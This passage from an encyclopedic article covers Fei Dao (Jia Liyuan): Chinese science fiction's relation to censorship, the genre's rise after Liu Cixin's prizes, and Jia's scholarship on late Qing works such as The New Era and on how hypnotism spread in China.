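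The claim is useful for winning over critics who expect literature to be about China, but it is too narrow as a description. It fits *Subway* well, but it fits Liu's cosmic stories only in part and hardly fits Fei Dao's own robots, which serve kings of no particular country. An academic and translator of the genre argues in Sixth Tone's *The Questionable 'Chinese-ness' of Chinese Sci-Fi* (2022) that the "Chinese" label may be good marketing but limits a genre that should have no limits. Song told The Wire China that new-wave writers take identity apart, whereas late Qing and communist writers had built it up. A version of Fei Dao's claim could still hold on that view, since a writer can be preoccupied with the country's future without being proud of the country.

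Ash believed that science fiction could convey things about China that realist fiction often couldn't, partly because censors were less strict with such an indirect form. When Ash raised the subject, Fei Dao answered cautiously that he was an author, not a magazine publisher, and wasn't sure exactly how publishers dealt with the censors. He said that whatever the subject, "you have to communicate with the censorship department", and that science fiction about something sensitive would meet objections just as realist fiction would.

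Song makes the bolder claim that it is a miracle the genre bypasses the censors. He suggests that they take it for pure fantasy, or find it safe because it spreads scientific knowledge. But two of his best examples never had to get past a publisher's censor. *China 2185* has circulated only online. Han Song's "My Country Does Not Dream", in which the government makes the whole population work in its sleep, had not been formally published when Song wrote about it in 2016, so he had to use the author's electronic copy. *The Three-Body Problem* was printed in China, but without Mao's name and with the Cultural Revolution scene moved to later in the book. On this evidence, Fei Dao's less dramatic answer was more accurate.

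There may also be good reason not to dwell on the question. Yen Ooi, who co-edited the *Vector* issue, complains that many Western readers interpret Chinese science fiction only in relation to censorship. Ooi writes that some authors have avoided setting stories in China, or refused English translations, for fear of being read that way.

### After *The Three-Body Problem*

In 2013 Fei Dao hoped that public praise for Liu Cixin's trilogy was slowly changing people's opinion of the genre. Two years later, Ken Liu's translation of the first volume became the first translated novel to win the Hugo Award for best novel, one of the top prizes in science fiction. Hao Jingfang's "Folding Beijing" won the Hugo for best novelette in 2016. Chau (2018) traces how public awareness of Chinese science fiction changed in these years and connects this change with the prestige of foreign prizes and the demands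 of the Chinese book market. In the introduction to *Broken Stars*, Ken Liu mentions the many readers who wrote to ask for more.

Fudan had changed as well. Amazing Stories' *Report on the "Science Fiction" Workshop at Fudan University* (2016) describes the university's first large academic conference on science fiction, which included twenty papers. The organisers, Song among them, moved the closing discussion to a hall for 500 people and almost filled it. Fei Dao took part as a writer and also gave a paper as Jia Liyuan. Song's paper was on the "invisible" in science fiction, which is also the subject of his article that opens with the hidden army.

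Fei Dao's essay "Science Fiction: Embarrassing No More" is the last piece in *Broken Stars*, after essays by Wang and Song. With that title he answers his complaint to Ash that people think adults who read science fiction are immature. Few scholars, if any, had studied the genre a decade or so earlier, so the reviewer for Words Without Borders took the existence of these essays, most of them by academics, as a sign that it had gone from niche to mainstream. Fei Dao asks in his essay what comes next, and the reviewer thinks it is impossible to tell.

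Wired (2021) valued the Chinese science fiction industry at 66 billion yuan, about $10 billion, and reported that the film of Liu's *The Wandering Earth* earned more than $300 million in its first week in 2019. *Cat Years in Cat Country*, a China Story podcast from shortly before Netflix released its adaptation of *The Three-Body Problem*, put the industry at $12 billion a year. Wired's total covers films, video games and theme parks as well as books, so it doesn't show whether readers still give up science fiction after they graduate, as Fei Dao had complained.

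The happier of the two futures in the talk has come much closer to happening. Song wrote in the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao in 2018 that the unknown army had become a new wave leading the science fiction world. But most of that success was Liu's, and Song had warned in 2016 that treating him as the genre's only hero could hide everything else in it. The success abroad is also narrower than the prizes suggest. Nicolas Cheetham, whose British firm publishes Liu, said in 2026 that science fiction still flows mostly from the West to China.

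Some of the new respectability comes from the state. Ooi notes that China officially recognises science fiction as an industry and a large contributor to its cultural trade, and the China Writers Association helped to organise the 2026 event. Song thinks that after Liu's foreign prizes made him a national hero, praise from national leaders gave the genre a sort of protection. He also thinks the government could almost use the film of *The Wandering Earth* to publicise its own policy, though he doesn't say this of Liu's original story. In 2010 Abrahamsen attributed the writers' frankness to nobody expecting them to speak for the country, and official favour makes that frankness harder to maintain.

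## Research on the first Chinese science fiction

As Jia Liyuan, Fei Dao has spent most of his scholarly career studying the science fiction of the late Qing, much of which is strange. He was talking about this field when he told Alec Ash that Chinese science fiction had been serious from the start.

### Why reformers wanted it

After Japan defeated China in the war of 1894–95, Chinese intellectuals agreed almost unanimously that a modern country needed modern fiction, according to Isaacson, Li and Song (2024) in their introduction to the essay collection *Chinese Science Fiction*. Liang Qichao, a reformer who had fled to Japan in 1898, acted on this belief. In 1902 he founded the magazine *New Fiction*, largely to print his own unfinished novel about a Chinese utopia sixty years in the future. The same year he published an essay calling for a revolution in fiction. *重訪「新中國」未來* (2021), an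 article on later Chinese visions of the future, quotes his slogan that whoever wants to renew the people must begin with new fiction. An advertisement for the magazine listed science fiction (科学小说) among the genres it would publish, along with political novels, romances and detective stories.

Liang wanted fiction to change how people thought and how they were governed. Ke (2022) explains in *The Paradox of Imagination* that science fiction was also meant to spread scientific knowledge. In 1903 Lu Xun, then an unknown student in Japan, translated Jules Verne's *From the Earth to the Moon* from a Japanese version. He wrote in the preface that ordinary readers find plain science tedious and doze off before the end, but absorb the same knowledge from a story without getting tired. He concluded that anyone who hoped to lead the Chinese people forward should start with science fiction.

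Accounts differ on how popular science fiction was in the late Qing. Song's *Preface* to the *Renditions* issue calls it one of the period's most popular genres. But Huang Yong (2005), in *晚清科學小說之衰蛻*, cites 1908 figures from the magazine *Xiaoshuo lin* (小說林). Detective stories came top with seven or eight in ten, while science fiction shared last place with military, adventure and inspirational books at one or two in ten. Huang concludes that the genre had risen and declined within a few years. Both accounts could be right if the genre was popular only briefly.

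### The monograph

Tsinghua University lists ten articles on the late Qing period that Jia published between 2015 and 2020. Peking University Press published his monograph, *"Modernity" and the "Unknown"* (《"现代"与"未知"》), in 2021. Early in the book, he discusses what "late Qing science fiction" means, a question he had already addressed in a 2017 paper.

According to Ke's summary of Jia's answer, late Qing writers did not have the term 科学幻想 ("science fantasy"), from which the modern Chinese name for the genre comes. What they called science fiction overlapped so much with "ideal fiction" and "political fiction" that it is hard to separate them, and some of it was about political utopias as well as technology. Jia still thinks the idea of science fantasy was already present. Science was supposed to be true and fiction was made up, and people's ideas kept changing as writers combined the two.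 Eventually, in the Republican period after 1911, they arrived at the term "science fantasy fiction".

Isaacson, Li and Song date that term later, to the People's Republic, and derive it from Russian. But they agree with Jia on the larger point, and cite his book when they call late Qing science fiction a "little cousin" of philosophical and political fiction. They add that a magazine could label similar works science fiction in one issue and utopian or political fiction in the next. A definition that required technology would therefore leave out much of what Liang and his contemporaries were trying to do.

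The starting date is also open to argument. Weber (2022), who reviewed the monograph for the European Research Centre for Chinese Studies, has also written a book on Chinese science fiction before 1902. The book's main source is an 1853 novel, *Records of Quelling the Bandits*, and Weber asks how such early elements of science fiction relate to the later, self-conscious genre. On this approach, Liang's magazine gave a name and a purpose to something that already partly existed.

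Jia puts both "modern" and "unknown" in quotation marks in his title, so he presumably doesn't take either term for granted. "Modern" is what the reformers wanted China to become. Judging by the subjects he chose, the "unknown" probably covers the future, which novelists had to invent, and discoveries that Chinese readers had only just heard of and nobody yet understood well.

One novel he examines in the book is Wu Jianren's *New Story of the Stone*, which began to appear in 1905. Its hero is Baoyu, the sheltered young man from the eighteenth-century classic *The Story of the Stone*. Wu places him in China around 1900, where he visits Shanghai, Wuhan and Beijing and worries about the trade deficit. He then reaches a utopia called the Civilized Realm. It has giant factories and an enormous museum but no working parliament, because its people have become so virtuous that the parliament's members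 handed their power back to the emperor.

In *Reimagining the Future City*, Xia (2026) calls Jia's study of this novel the most systematic and his book the most comprehensive treatment of late Qing science fiction so far. Jia pays particular attention to Baoyu's relative Xue Pan, a merchant who first worships Western goods and then joins the Boxer Rebellion, the anti-foreign uprising that ended in 1901. In Jia's reading, both of these opposite attitudes contributed to the rejection of modernity in the real China.

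Xia doesn't think this reading is wrong, but worries that it makes Xue Pan too simple a contrast to the hero. Despite his failings, Xue Pan has become part of the city, while Baoyu criticises it in private and changes nothing. Xia also finds that Jia, like most scholars in the field, is mainly interested in national identity and literary history, so Xia looks instead at how Wu arranges the novel's cities and gardens. This is a reasonable criticism of Jia's emphasis, but it weakens his findings less, since Xia relies on his reconstruction of how the novel draws on other texts.

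The monograph also won China's two main science fiction prizes, the Chinese Nebula Award in 2022 and the Galaxy Award in 2023, according to the contributor's note in Isaacson, Li and Song's collection.

### "Soul-Stealing Sand"

*The New Era* (新纪元), a novel published under a pen name in 1908, is set in 1999. In Huang's summary, China has become a leading power with a constitution, a billion people and an army of six million, and has taken back all the territory that foreign countries had forced it to lease. The white nations are suspicious and band together against it. Fighting then breaks out in Hungary between white inhabitants and a yellow population descended from the Huns, whose king asks the Chinese emperor for help. China sends an expedition to Europe under a commander who is an expert in physics and chemistry.

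Weapons decide the war, among them the "soul-stealing sand" (追魂砂) that gives Jia's article its title. The name could belong to a magic weapon in *Journey to the West*, the sixteenth-century novel about a monk and his supernatural companions. Scholars had long treated such weapons as leftovers from old novels about spirits and demons, and Huang still described *The New Era* as a mix of historical romance and demon story with modern weapons added.

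According to the abstract in Science Fiction Studies' *Article Abstracts* (2018), Jia shows that the novelist borrowed the weapons from newspaper and magazine reports on the latest Western inventions. Isaacson, Li and Song describe how news of radium, the radioactive metal that Marie and Pierre Curie discovered in 1898, passed from the Chinese popular science press into *The New Era* in the same way. They note that novelists of the period sometimes copied such reports word for word. The novelist may have had radium in mind for the soul-stealing sand, which could plausibly be a radioactive powder.

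On Jia's view, the novelist was keeping up with the news, and the sand looks like magic to later readers partly because they have forgotten the reports. The older view was that he had failed to get away from the supernatural. The two explanations can be combined, since a novelist could take a device from a newspaper and then give it a name and a role in battle that readers of demon stories would recognise. Late Qing authors often borrowed from older fiction in this way.

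The other half of the article is about time. The novelist who wrote *The New Era* championed a calendar that counted years from the Yellow Emperor, the legendary ancestor of the Chinese. The word 纪元 in the title can mean either an era or the starting point of such a count. Jia finds that this supposedly native calendar copies the Gregorian one. Chinese people had usually counted years from the start of each emperor's reign or in repeating cycles of sixty. The new calendar, like the Gregorian, instead used a single continuous count that began with one founding figure.

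Jia adds that China's own ways of measuring time still played a part in the novel, and that the mixture of systems gave the author a starting point for telling a story about the future. The idea of a century was also new. *重訪「新中國」未來* describes the twentieth as the first "century" with which Chinese intellectuals consciously identified. The novelist set the war in 1999, a date that is dramatic only in the Western calendar.

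Jia concludes that the author imagined Chinese and Western culture in a contest that only one of them could win, and that racist ideas shaped his picture of the world. In Jia's view, the author unknowingly reproduced the logic of colonialism, and his "future of China" is little more than a description of the West of his own day. The plot supports this reading, since China proves its greatness by sending an army to another continent.

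Late Qing novels have acquired a patriotic use. Xia recalls how people rediscovered them around the Shanghai World Expo of 2010, since Lu Shi'e's *New China* had imagined a world's fair in the city's Pudong district a hundred years earlier. Wen Jiabao, then prime minister, cited such hopes in a speech. Jia's reading of *The New Era* suggests that these novelists were describing the powers that frightened them, with China in the leading role, more than they were predicting China's rise. He also examined colonialism in a 2016 paper on *Tales of the Moon Colony* (1904), a novel about explorers in a balloon. Isaacson, Li and Song consider it the first attempt at a science fiction novel in Chinese.

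### People as machines

Jia published an article on humanoid machines in 2019 and an English chapter on the subject, "Intelligent Humanoid Machines", in Isaacson, Li and Song's collection in 2024. The chapter's subtitle refers to "physical and mental transformation", so the machines in the title seem to be human beings rather than robots. Gan (2025), in *Review of Chinese Science Fiction*, reports that Jia shows how the idea of the body as a machine spread through late Qing culture, and connects it with the period's fascination with mesmerism and hypnotism.

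Mesmerism began with Franz Mesmer, an eighteenth-century physician who believed he could cure people by directing an invisible magnetic fluid through their bodies. Hypnotism grew out of it in the nineteenth century, after doctors rejected the idea of the fluid but continued to put patients into trances. Liang Qichao helped introduce both to Chinese readers, and Isaacson, Li and Song note that Jia's chapter details how Liang used another of his magazines, *New Citizen*, to do so.

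The subject would understandably appeal to a reformer like Liang, who wanted to renew the people. That normally takes schools, newspapers and a great deal of time, but it might be done faster if the mind was part of a machine and a hypnotist could adjust it from outside.

Xu Nianci's comic story "New Tales of Mr. Braggadocio", from about 1904, takes this thinking much further. The narrator's soul separates from his body, and he explores the solar system and the centre of the earth. He then perfects "brain electricity", an improvement to the human body that lets people communicate by telepathy and makes most modern technology unnecessary. Hypnotism remained a subject for science fiction after the dynasty fell. In Gu Junzheng's "Dream of Peace" (1940), it has become a weapon, and an American spy discovers that an enemy nation is about to hypnotise the American public with false promises of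 peace.

In 2020 Jia published a separate article in *Science and Culture Review*, which is not a literary journal, on the history of how hypnotism spread in China from 1839 to 1911. That period begins more than sixty years before Liang founded *New Citizen*, so Liang was joining a long process. As in the work on the sand in *The New Era*, Jia looks for what people at the time could have read about a subject before deciding how fantastic a story is.

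This approach makes "pseudoscience" an awkward word for the period, because someone reading Liang's magazine had little way of knowing that radium would survive as science and mesmerism would not. Gan applies the word to hypnotism and mesmerism, and a modern reader would agree at least about the magnetic fluid. Ke finds doubts about science and breaches of scientific common sense in the novels of these years, and treats them as a paradox in a genre that was meant to promote science. Some of the paradox disappears if the novelists were faithfully repeating what they had read.

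Gan praises the collection's late Qing chapters, including Jia's, for their grounding in historical sources and archives, but finds that the book should have discussed some of its arguments more openly in relation to one another.

### Courses and grants

Jia's state-funded projects fit this approach. The title of his 2016 project places late Qing science fiction "in the context of modern thought", which describes his work on hypnotism and humanoid machines well. Liang's essay and Lu Xun's preface are the obvious starting points for his 2017 project on modern theories of science fiction.

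Besides his course on writing science fiction, Jia teaches "Film: Culture and Society" at Tsinghua. In 2019 he published an article that dates the birth of Chinese science fiction cinema to 1939.
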